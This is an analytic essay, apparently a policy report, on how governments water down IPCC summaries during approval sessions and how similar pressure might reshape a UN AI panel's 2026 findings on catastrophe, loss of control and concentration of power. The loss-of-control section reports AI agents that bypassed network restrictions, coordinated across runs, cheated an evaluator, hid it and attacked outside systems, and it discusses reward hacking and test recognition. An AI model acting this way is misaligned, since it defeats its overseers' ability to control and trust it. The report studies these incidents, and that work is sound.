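The content of the boxes mattered too. The Yokohama box linked each risk to a level of warming and a body of research, so the authors could settle many disputes by referring to their chapter. The Copenhagen box dealt directly with the aim of a treaty, a year before governments were due to adopt a new climate agreement in Paris. Some countries wanted it to mention financial support and international cooperation, but others considered this prescriptive. Governments could also give up the Copenhagen box more easily because they had already approved much of the relevant science in Yokohama.

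Mach and colleagues also point to how the chairs ran the sessions, although Field, one of the paper's four authors, had himself co-chaired the Yokohama session.

The Panel's sentence about catastrophic outcomes is as general as the aim in Article 2, which would make it vulnerable in an approval session. But it is not tied to a treaty, so governments would have less reason to fear that accepting it would commit them to anything. The authors could probably protect it best by splitting it into specific claims about, for example, how much an AI system helps an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. Delegates might still argue about each claim, but the authors could show them test results.

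### Whether calibrated language would protect the finding

The Panel's "may" has no fixed meaning. IPCC authors have two scales for expressing how sure they are. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is, how much there is, and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, which authors state only when they can quantify it. The summary that the IPCC (2014) released after the Yokohama session describes these scales in a separate box, which delegates approved unchanged.

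| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Fixed terms make it harder for a government to change the strength of a finding unnoticed. In Copenhagen, for example, the draft summary gave a carbon budget of about 2,900 billion tonnes for a "likely" chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Saudi Arabia wanted the text to include budgets for lower probabilities, which are larger. Delegates put the larger budgets in footnotes, and the sentence kept its original figure, now with a stated probability of more than 66%.

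The protection fails if governments remove the confidence level. In Brussels in 2007, the authors had "very high confidence" that regional climate change was affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia wanted to reduce this to "high confidence", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2007). The authors explained that several independent lines of evidence, each deserving high confidence, justified a higher level when they all agreed. They asked for a footnote recording their view if delegates changed the wording, and formally protested. The United States then suggested omitting the confidence level. The approved sentence has neither a confidence level nor a footnote.

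Neither scale measures how bad an outcome would be, which is a further problem for findings about low-probability catastrophes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel estimated that AI-assisted fraud had a 95% chance of costing $100 billion over ten years, and that an AI-enabled attack had a 5% chance of costing $10 trillion. The expected loss (probability multiplied by cost) would be $95 billion for the fraud and $500 billion for the attack. But in calibrated language the fraud would be "very likely" and the attack "very unlikely", so an official who skimmed the summary might worry only about the fraud.

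The terms are also imprecise at the lower end. "Very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%, so authors who had estimated an 8% chance of disaster could not call the term inaccurate, even if they feared that readers would take it to mean almost impossible. To prevent that misreading, they would have to insist on including the number.

Governments can also treat limited confidence as a reason to omit a finding. India argued in Valencia that the summary should exclude statements with only medium confidence. Germany, Japan and Austria replied that policymakers need to know about large-scale impacts even when confidence is not high. France also wanted delegates to consider findings with very high consequences, but the United States disagreed.

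Those who wanted to include such findings had some success. Delegates accepted the authors' proposed sentence saying that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could add more to sea level within a century than models projected. The sentence gave no probability, but it explained that the models left out processes scientists had recently observed in the ice. At the same session, however, delegates agreed to a request from the United States to remove the words "long-term and irreversible impacts" from a heading, although the authors pointed out that extinction is irreversible.

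Governments seem more willing to accept the general principle of considering severe outcomes than particular examples of them. In Yokohama, they approved without comment a statement that assessments should consider "low-probability outcomes with large consequences". A sentence about hundreds of millions of people affected by coastal flooding was dropped in the same session.

Adding a confidence level to the Panel's warning might therefore make it easier to remove. "Low confidence" could accurately describe the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a government could use the label to argue that the finding belonged only in the full report. A better approach may be to follow the ice-sheet sentence by describing how the catastrophe could happen and what scientists have already observed, then saying that they cannot estimate its probability.

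Report authors might also choose a milder word themselves. *The existential risk space of climate change* reports that the term "existential" did not appear in the IPCC's fifth assessment. With one exception, it was also absent from the three later special reports on 1.5°C of warming, the oceans and land. The article notes that climate researchers have not widely adopted the term, so governments may not have caused its absence. AI researchers use such language more often, so a panel of them might be less inclined to avoid it.

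### What governments have said at AI summits

Governments have already agreed on some wording about severe AI risks. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most advanced AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a statement that used the milder term "severe risks" but described the risks in more detail. These included AI systems that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could evade human oversight.

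The Paris statement of February 2025 focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained no comparable warning. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A year later, the New Delhi summit declaration mostly emphasized access to AI and its use for economic and social development.

The declarations show which words governments have publicly agreed to. A delegate from a country that signed at Bletchley would find it hard to argue that "catastrophic" does not belong in a serious document about AI, because the authors could point to that signature. But governments change. The United States signed in 2023 under one administration and refused to sign in Paris under another.

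The declarations from Bletchley and later summits are much weaker evidence of how governments would treat a scientific finding. Diplomats negotiated them as political texts and did not have to make them match a body of evidence. The language may have become milder after Bletchley because governments were less worried about catastrophe, or only because later hosts chose other subjects. The signatories also changed each time. A country that disliked a declaration could decline to sign it and let the others go ahead, whereas in an approval session its objection could keep a sentence out of the summary.

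Governments that disagree about most things might also find it easy to agree on a weaker warning. In the IPCC sessions that Hai studied, governments divided mainly between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as China. They divided this way much less often when the science was uncertain. Hai thinks this is because large polluters all benefit from weaker findings, and uncertainty lets them ask together for weaker wording. He describes the result as "only suggestive".

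If the same applies to AI, the United States and China might both prefer cautious wording about catastrophe, since the evidence is uncertain and their companies build nearly all the leading models. Large polluters with opposing views of the international order have worked together in this way at the IPCC, so the two countries could do the same despite the growing disagreement described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

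### A possible approved sentence

The precedents suggest that the Panel's warning would probably survive but become longer and more qualified. The following sentence is an illustration that no government or panel has proposed.

> Without appropriate safeguards, some uses of advanced AI could cause severe and potentially catastrophic harm, but there is still limited evidence on how likely such harm is.

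The word "catastrophic" remains, partly because so many governments accepted it at Bletchley. The condition about safeguards resembles the phrase "without additional abatement" that Saudi Arabia added to the sentence on fossil fuel infrastructure in 2023. The final clause serves the same purpose as the statement in the approved 2014 text on economic damage that few estimates existed.

The authors would have difficulty refusing this sentence because every part of it is defensible. The main loss is the Panel's account of the cause. The Panel blamed a gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks, which implies that companies and governments are not keeping up. In the illustration, the cause is "some uses" of AI, which shifts attention to the people who misuse it. Someone who checked only for the word "catastrophic" would miss this change.

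Governments might also replace "catastrophic" with "severe", as in Seoul, especially if the authors could not define the stronger word. They seem less likely to delete the sentence, but deletion would become a real possibility if the sentence came up late in a session or if a government, such as that of the United States, opposed the whole summary.

The prediction would be wrong if governments approved an AI summary that kept both the warning and its cause without adding a condition or caveat. It would also be wrong if they strengthened the warning, for example if countries with no large AI companies insisted on describing the harm in more detail. Small island states have often done this at the IPCC, but it is not yet clear which countries would do it for AI.

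Even if an approved sentence turned out as predicted, the Panel itself might have softened the warning, so researchers would also need to see the experts' draft. They could also run a mock session in which former IPCC delegates negotiated the July executive summary and some of the Panel's members defended it. The participants would have no instructions from their governments, so the text would probably face less pressure than in a real session, but the exercise would show which words were hardest to defend.

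## Findings about loss of human control

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". This is firmer than its warning about catastrophe, which contains the word "may". The Panel added that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. It also reported that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which makes it harder to tell whether a control method works.

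Most of the Panel's evidence in July came from laboratories. By September it could also describe an incident that had affected two companies.

### The September brief

Between May and July, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

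Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions, which Bengio listed as "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what people intended. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that all three had now come together in a real system.

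The Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. More seriously, it warns that current training methods "can lead agents to adopt goals of their own", and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. This can happen through reward hacking, in which developers reward an agent for a high score and the agent learns to raise the score in ways they did not want.

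The Panel separates what happened in 2026 from what more capable agents might do later. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It describes safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations, so a government would struggle to call the brief prescriptive.

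Separating facts from future possibilities would help the authors defend the facts in an approval session, but it would also make it easier for delegates to cut text selectively. A government could accept the account of the incident and propose leaving everything about future agents to the full report. Delegates might also keep the statement that the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control and drop the warning against taking comfort from it.

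### A general claim based on a few cases

The claim about training methods would probably meet the most resistance, because the Panel infers a general cause from a small number of cases. But the Panel claims only that a training method "can" produce a certain behaviour, and one case is enough to show that if researchers know the training caused it. They would need many cases to show that it usually does. The claim is therefore most open to challenge on whether the training caused the behaviour.

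All three conditions contributed to the incident, so a delegate could truthfully blame any of them. A government that wanted to protect its AI companies could argue that better network security would have prevented the break-in, and ask for a sentence about cybersecurity instead. The Panel answers that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes, so security that works today may fail later. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument about future agents that one incident cannot settle.

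Independent researchers have challenged the Panel on the same point. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its developers built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, take away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They see this as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and think company liability is sufficient grounds for action without a contested theory about catastrophe. They also warn against treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of intentions, since it may only be text that is plausible given the training data.

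The Panel had anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from companies' choices about training, evaluation and deployment. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel also described agents as having "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group, which is hard to read as shorthand. Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, takes a position between the two. He calls the incident a textbook example of reward hacking, but thinks the risk comes from the freedom to act that people gave the model.

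Other incidents make it less likely that the behaviour was just one company's mistake. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the British government body gave agents built on several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters.

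None of these incidents isolates the effect of training. To isolate it, researchers would have to train otherwise similar agents in different ways, put them in the same environment and compare what they did. Until there are enough such experiments, a delegate would have fair scientific grounds to ask how the authors knew that training was responsible.

### A named company

The brief also names OpenAI in its title and text. The IPCC precedents offer little guidance on naming companies, since delegates mostly argued about countries, regions and groups of countries. But a government that objects to a sentence about its own emissions would presumably object to one about a leading company it hosts. It could also argue that the sentence might be used in court. Alabama has opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting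 US Investigation* (2026).

That page is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, and its AI-generated summary also names Meta and Anthropic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that the information does not represent its official views or those of its members. The UN AI Panel's July report has a similar disclaimer. Such disclaimers make it easier for an international body to name a company, because no government has to endorse the text. Governments could hardly disclaim a summary they had approved line by line.

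Some governments might want to keep the company's name. China, for instance, could see an advantage in a sentence about an American company's failure. It might also ask for context, such as Küsters's observation that a Chinese model helped contain the attack. The United States might then accept the sentence only if it covered AI developers in general, and the compromise would probably omit the name.

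### The word "discernible"

In 1995 the IPCC had to persuade governments to accept another claim about a cause. In 1990 it had written that scientists were unlikely to detect human-caused climate change unequivocally for a decade or more. By 1995 scientists could compare the observed pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. A brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Sulphate particles from pollution mainly cool the northern hemisphere. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) explains that models matched the observations much better when scientists included both greenhouse gases and sulphates.

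Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid that November to approve the summary. The draft said that "more convincing evidence" of a human effect was emerging from these studies. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to change this to "some preliminary evidence". The draft of chapter 8 in the full report supported their wording, because it had used the word "preliminary" about the same studies. Houghton, who co-chaired the session, recalls that the meeting debated the word for an hour and a half. Every other delegate who spoke thought the evidence in the chapter was stronger than that, and the approved sentence began "More convincing recent evidence".

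Delegates spent well over another hour on the main conclusion. They considered whether the "balance", "weight" or "preponderance" of evidence "points to", "suggests" or "indicates" a human influence that is "appreciable", "detectable", "measurable" or "discernible". According to Houghton, a British delegate proposed very late that "discernible" replace "appreciable", and the meeting applauded. The approved sentence reads: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

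This wording was weaker than "appreciable" but probably more accurate. The same paragraph says scientists had only a limited ability to quantify the human influence, so a word implying a large effect would have gone beyond the evidence. The sentence was also no weaker than the October draft of chapter 8, which concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate".

People who attended the session disagree about whether it improved the summary as a whole. Houghton thought the final text was clearer, more accurate and better presented than the draft. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes in his notes on the meeting, *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, that the chairman panicked and that all the wording in the last few hours was Saudi Arabia's. The interpreters left at about 8 pm, and by the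 end only about 30% of the countries remained.

Trenberth says, for example, that most people in the room favoured his suggested section heading, which said that particles from human activity "tend to mask global warming". The approved heading says that they "tend to produce negative radiative forcings". Both phrases are correct, but few ministers would understand from the second that pollution was hiding part of the warming. Neither Houghton nor Trenberth was a neutral judge of the meeting, because Houghton had run it and Trenberth was an author whose suggestions had been rejected.

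One delegate changed his mind because of the evidence. Kenya's representative, a trained scientist, had proposed dropping chapter 8. He then spent hours in a drafting group where the authors explained their models and statistical tests. The Saudi delegation, which had led the opposition, sent nobody. When it objected again in plenary, the Kenyan said that he too came from a small delegation but had managed to attend, and that he now supported the chapter. Edwards and Schneider credit him with stopping the opposition from growing. Schneider was in the drafting group and quoted the Kenyan's remarks from memory.

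### The quarrel over chapter 8

The dispute about the causes of warming continued after governments agreed on the summary. In December 1995 Benjamin Santer, who led the team that wrote chapter 8, revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and others, including some made in Madrid. After the full report came out in mid-1996, the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, accused the chapter's authors of rewriting it without authority and suppressing uncertainty. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made similar accusations in the Wall Street Journal. Santer spent much of that summer answering the accusations.

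The critics could point to real changes. Santer had removed a concluding summary from the end of the chapter. The revised text also no longer included the draft's answer, "We do not know", to the question of when scientists would detect climate change and be able to attribute it unambiguously to humans.

Santer, Wigley and colleagues (1996), in *Reply to Energy Daily Article*, gave a reason for each change. The concluding summary was removed because no other chapter had one as well as an executive summary, and about half of the deleted material had moved to another section. The "We do not know" passage had confused delegates by combining detection, which means showing that a change is unusual, with attribution, which means showing what caused it. The new text said that scientists disagreed about whether they had already detected human-caused change, and that few would claim completely unambiguous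 attribution. The chapter still devoted more than four and a half pages to uncertainties in natural climate variability and in the expected human effect.

On this evidence the charge of fraud was unfounded, and no member government supported it. But Edwards and Schneider found that the IPCC's rules at the time neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. They also quote an editorial in which the editors of the journal Nature generally rejected the accusations but said the changes might have caused a subtle shift in favour of the report's conclusions. The IPCC now requires authors to list their consistency changes in writing, which makes such an accusation easier to check.

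An AI panel would need a rule like this before its first approval session. AI companies have at least as much at stake as the energy companies did, and could use any unexplained difference between two versions of a chapter to discredit the finding. As a first step, the UN AI Panel has promised to keep earlier versions of its brief online when it posts new ones.

### "Very high confidence" in 2007

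Delegates had argued in Madrid about what the evidence showed, and in Brussels in 2007 they argued about how sure the authors could be. According to IISD's session record, *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), China and Saudi Arabia were isolated in wanting to lower "very high confidence" to "high confidence" in the sentence on natural systems. France, Austria, Belgium, Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada were among those that wanted to keep the authors' assessment. Britain suggested using a probability term, "very likely", but China opposed that too.

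At the time, "very high confidence" meant at least a nine in ten chance of being correct, and "high confidence" about eight in ten. A calculation shows why the authors thought their independent lines of evidence together justified the higher level. If a claim starts at even odds and one line of evidence raises its probability to 80%, the odds become 4 to 1. Each further independent line of the same strength multiplies the odds by four, so a second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third to 64 to 1, or 98%.

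The argument depends on the studies being independent. If two studies had used the same temperature records, the second would have added less than the calculation suggests. China could have legitimately objected by identifying such an overlap, but according to the record, it said only that scientists in its delegation disagreed.

The argument went back to the plenary early on Friday morning, after delegates had worked through the night. The Daily Illini's *Climate report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes* (2007) describes a deadlock that lasted several hours, until an American proposal to drop the confidence level ended it. The United States had earlier defended the authors' wording, so it proposed the deletion to end the deadlock and had not asked for a weaker sentence. Japan backed the authors' request for a footnote, but the request failed.

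The approved sentence was stronger than the draft in one respect. The draft referred to natural systems "in some oceans", while the approved version says that observational evidence from "most oceans" shows the effect, according to a side-by-side comparison published by DeSmog, a website that covers climate disinformation. A reader who saw only the approved sentence might even think it more certain than the draft, although it no longer says how sure the authors were.

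The question of independence would also come up in a session on AI. The incidents at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both took place in cybersecurity tests, where agents are supposed to attack computer systems, and AI companies use broadly similar training methods. The two incidents therefore should not count as fully independent, though together they are stronger evidence than either alone. An author who claimed "very high confidence" in the role of training would be easier to challenge than the climate scientists were.

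### How to tell a correction from political weakening

A government's motives are a poor guide to whether its edit is legitimate, because a government with bad motives can still have a good argument. Saudi Arabia wanted to weaken the 1995 summary, but it had also noticed a real inconsistency between the summary and the draft chapter. A more useful test is whether the new wording matches the underlying evidence better than the old wording did.

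By this test, replacing "appreciable" with "discernible" was a legitimate correction, because the studies had detected a human influence without measuring its size well. "Preliminary" would probably have failed, judging by the other delegates' reading of the chapter. The 2007 deletion also fails, because the evidence had not changed and the summary no longer conveyed the authors' confidence in it. Trenberth's example shows that an edit can make a sentence worse while keeping it accurate, so the test has to cover emphasis and clarity as well as literal truth.

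The table applies the test to some edits that governments might propose to the Panel's findings on loss of control.

| Possible edit | Match with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Change methods "are lacking" to "no method has been shown to be reliable" | Better, because it is more precise and just as strong |
| Change "are lacking" to "continue to develop" | Worse, because readers would not learn that reliable methods do not yet exist |
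| Add that poor cybersecurity contributed to the incident | Better, because the Panel reports this itself |
| Attribute the incident only to poor cybersecurity | Worse, because it leaves out how the agents behaved |
| Add that researchers disagree about the role of training | Better, if the full report describes the disagreement |
| Delete the claim about training | Worse, unless the authors could not support even the word "can" |
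| Replace "OpenAI" with "an AI developer" | Slightly worse, because readers would find it harder to check the facts |

The criticism from Tucker and colleagues shows why it helps to judge each edit separately. A delegate could cite them to argue for removing the claim about training, and might have a point. But they want more attention to the company's responsibility, so a delegate who also asked to remove OpenAI's name would be citing them selectively.

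The test requires a full report that was finished before the session and is specific enough to compare with the summary. If authors can change the chapter afterwards, as in 1995, the comparison should use the earlier version and treat each later change as a separate edit. The September brief is a harder case because it does not summarize a longer assessment. Before submitting a brief like this for approval, the Panel would need to publish the evidence for and against each claim. References for every sentence protected the carbon budget chapter's finding in much the same way, but there were several years of published studies to cite.

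### A possible approved passage

If governments had to approve the Panel's findings on loss of control, the result might look something like this invented passage.

In 2026, AI agents under evaluation bypassed security restrictions and gained unauthorised access to external computer systems. Researchers do not yet fully understand what causes such behaviour. Further research could improve methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control.

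Governments would probably let the summary mention the incident, because both companies have disclosed it and METR has investigated it. A government would look foolish if it denied the incident, and Britain has reported a similar one of its own. Governments would be much less likely to let the summary name the company.

The call for research would be the easiest part to approve. Governments have little to lose from it, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a government-convened statement of research priorities, already has a chapter on control. But the call would also replace the Panel's finding that reliable methods are lacking. Readers told that research "could improve" control methods might assume that the existing ones work fairly well.

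The claim about training methods would be the most contested, and this version omits it. The authors would have difficulty rejecting "not yet fully understood" because it is true, but the phrase leaves out the explanation that worries the Panel most. It would also suit companies that prefer not to change how they train their models, and governments that want those companies to stay ahead.

The Madrid meeting suggests that a better outcome is possible. Edwards and Schneider calculate that caveats make up three quarters of the paragraph containing the "discernible" sentence, but the sentence still became famous. An AI panel could also surround its claim with caveats and write that "the balance of evidence suggests that current training methods can lead AI agents to pursue unintended goals". To persuade a reluctant government to approve that sentence, the authors would probably need experiments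 that distinguish the effect of training from that of the environment, much as the atmospheric patterns helped to distinguish the effect of greenhouse gases from that of the sun.

The prediction would be wrong if governments approved the claim about training without a caveat, or if they kept the company's name. It would also be wrong in the other direction if they refused to mention the incident.

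## Findings about concentration of power

A summary on loss of control would mainly describe AI systems and the companies that train them, but one on concentration of power would also describe some of the governments reading it. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the American and Chinese shares of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and warned that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

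Delegates could accept part of this finding and reject the rest. The Panel reports a measurement (a few places hold most of the computing power), names the two leading states, and describes a possible political consequence. Governments at the IPCC and IPBES have treated measurements, names and political judgements very differently.

### The Panel's figures and its warning

The Panel's section on concentration gives a second measure, the number of notable AI models that each country's institutions produced in 2025. The table's percentages for models are calculated from those counts.

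| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

The United States and China together account for about nine tenths of both the computing power and the notable models counted here. The United States has five times as much of this computing power as China but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. Because China has about four times as many people, the American lead in computing power per person is roughly twentyfold. All of these comparisons are accurate, and a delegate could ask for whichever one suited his or her government.

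The executive summary is also slightly less careful than the section it summarizes. It refers to the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, while the section refers to the 500 "largest-known" clusters, which leaves out any that their owners have kept secret. The difference is larger for the political warning. The executive summary refers to "authoritarian capture", a phrase it doesn't define, but the section mentions only "concerns about impacts on democracy and on human rights" and "possible regulatory capture". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it, a much more familiar problem than an authoritarian takeover.

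A delegate who noticed this could fairly argue for the milder wording, as Saudi Arabia did in 1995 after finding the word "preliminary" in a draft chapter. To keep "authoritarian capture", the Panel's members would have to point to evidence for it elsewhere in the report.

The Panel lists three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market for one step in making AI chips: ASML "in Europe", TSMC "in East Asia" and NVIDIA "in the United States". TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, and delegates in an approval session would almost certainly have argued over the word "Taiwan". Even without such a session, the Panel may have chosen "East Asia" to avoid that dispute, though it also wrote "Europe" rather than "the Netherlands" for ASML.

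### The country groups in Berlin

The closest precedent for naming states in a summary is the IPCC session in Berlin in April 2014, where 107 governments met to approve its summary on limiting emissions. The draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries, which included China and Brazil, were growing fast.

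The authors had scientific reasons for this choice. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPCC Working Group III* (2014), they told delegates that researchers often group countries by income and that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Using four groups kept countries similar within each group and the groups clearly distinct.

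Opponents replied that the World Bank had not designed its categories for climate change, that income did not "capture history", and that sorting countries by income at one point in time biased the results. Some said that "science has been manipulated for political purposes".

The objection about timing has some merit. Suppose a country was poor in 1990, when it emitted 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and had reached upper-middle income by 2010, when it emitted 8 billion. The increase of 6 billion tonnes belongs to the upper-middle-income group if researchers sort countries by their income in 2010, but to the poor group if they sort by income in 1990. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who all helped write the full report, later made a similar point about how the choice of year changes the political story, according to Energy Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* (2014).

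The opponents also objected to the categories themselves, which a contact group argued about for three days. Some countries suggested a footnote stating that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others rejected it as insufficient. The authors then offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on methods, while keeping roughly the same four groups. Several countries opposed that too. They preferred categories such as "developed" and "developing" countries, which the authors said would hide how little the poorest countries emitted.

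On Friday evening the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer told the plenary that the contact group had failed, and delegates agreed to delete the figures. According to Mach and colleagues, the summary lost three figures and ten panels that classified countries by region or income. The group couldn't agree on replacement text either. Many participants opposed the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", and the authors found phrases like "some other countries" uninformative, so they proposed deleting the passages.

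One country wanted to keep at least the references to the chapters containing the data. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and delegates removed two of the references. A minister reading the approved summary would therefore not have learned that the comparison existed.

Germany also asked to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which said that ten countries accounted for about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. The sentence did not name the countries, but delegates still couldn't agree on it. Any delegate could have guessed most of the list, so leaving out names may not be enough to save a finding about concentration.

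Delegates approved exact measurements that were not broken down by country. They agreed, for example, that energy supply was responsible for 47% of the growth in annual emissions between 2000 and 2010, and industry for 30%. But they agreed that countries' past and future contributions to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere "are different" without saying how.

Like the emerging economies, rich countries reportedly removed text that was inconvenient for them. Gupta (2014), an Indian economist who coordinated one of the chapters, cited newspaper reports that they had struck out language implying that they should pay large sums to developing countries. He also complained that the summary did not mention that emissions per person are highly unequal across countries. His criticism was almost the opposite of other authors', since he thought the full report focused unfairly on growth in the developing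 world.

### Stavins and the co-chairs

At about 10 pm on the same Friday, delegates reached the section on international cooperation. They disagreed at once about whether to call the UN climate convention the "primary" forum for tackling climate change, a label the United States opposed. The co-chairs gave a small group two hours to work on the section.

In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) reports that several of the delegates in the group, perhaps most, said they were also negotiators in the UN climate talks. The section assessed research on how well such talks and agreements had worked, so these delegates were judging studies of their own work. Stavins called this "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". He wrote that nearly all of them rejected any text that did not fit their government's negotiating position, and that in some cases one or two countries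 were enough to remove an example. The plenary approved what was left at about 3 am.

The section shrank by 66%, from 677 words to 233, according to Mach and colleagues. Stavins puts the loss at almost 75%. The figures probably differ because Stavins seems to have started from a later draft, finished on the first morning of the session.

The remaining text was mostly uncontroversial description. For instance, governments agreed that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, offered lessons about participation and environmental effectiveness, but the approved sentence left out the lessons themselves.

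Stavins said the problem was "structural, not personal". He said the delegates were doing their jobs, and he did not blame any country or group of countries. He thought the IPCC had put them in an impossible position by asking them to unanimously approve text about themselves. He urged the IPCC to direct readers to the technical summary and the chapters instead. In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he pointed out that governments had only deleted text from the section and never added any.

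In their reply, published by the IPCC, the co-chairs defended the process and called the summary scientifically credible. They also conceded that it represented "the current consensus between governments", even if scientists would have liked that consensus to be much broader. This description is probably accurate, but few readers would expect a scientific summary to represent what governments agree on. A minister who finds nothing in the summary about how well climate treaties work could easily assume that researchers know little about the subject.

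An AI panel's warning about authoritarian capture would create the same conflict of interest. Delegates would have to approve a sentence about how governments might abuse power, and some would represent governments that other delegates consider authoritarian.

### Why the Berlin text was lost

Scientists who wrote the full report disagreed about what had gone wrong, and three groups of them published their explanations in *Science* that July. David Victor, a political scientist who wrote one of the articles with two colleagues, blamed the requirement for consensus. He said in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) that governments with the power to approve a summary will use that power to keep out anything "politically inconvenient". He named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that had objected to the classification, and thought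 the public should look to national assessments for findings on such controversial subjects.

Dubash and his colleagues considered that too simple. They argued that data on countries' emissions always have political implications, so authors cannot avoid politics by keeping governments at a distance. They wanted scientists and governments to talk earlier and more often, and they thought approval was worth preserving because it gave governments a stake in the result.

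Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments that governments and experts sent on the report gave any sign of the fight over country data. If he is right, the objectors either noticed the problem late or saw no advantage in raising it early. Neither explanation suggests that another round of consultation would have settled it. But written comments are a poor test of what Dubash and his colleagues proposed, since delegates might say more in conversation than in writing.

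Edenhofer, who had chaired much of the session, thought the main problem was "the entanglement of facts and values", not organisation or procedure. He said so in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, published by PIK, the German climate institute where he worked. He and a colleague suggested that future reports should present several perspectives on a disputed question.

A summary on AI could show computing power, notable models and computing power per person side by side in a table, so that no government could say the authors had picked the measure that made it look worst. The table would not satisfy a government that wants no comparison at all. In Berlin, the authors offered more than one version of their categories, and the opponents accepted none of them.

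The conflict over values also can't explain everything that happened in Berlin. Germany's sentence about the ten largest emitters didn't use income groups and required very little judgement, but it still failed. Victor's explanation fits that case best.

The figures that governments removed from the summary stayed in the full report, and Victor and his colleagues published one in Science. Journalists, including Pidcock (2014) in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, then reported on what governments had removed. An AI panel could expect similar coverage if delegates deleted its percentages, especially since the percentages are already public in the July report.

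### Fossil fuels as a "root cause"

A widely repeated story about the March 2023 session seems to be another example of governments refusing to name a cause. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes a journalist who wrote that Finland tried to say fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out of the summary.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record supports only part of this. During a discussion of renewable energy costs, Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, wanted to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Finland supported the addition, remarking that fossil fuel use was the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed adding Denmark's sentence. The record does not show that Finland proposed its remark as text for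 the summary.

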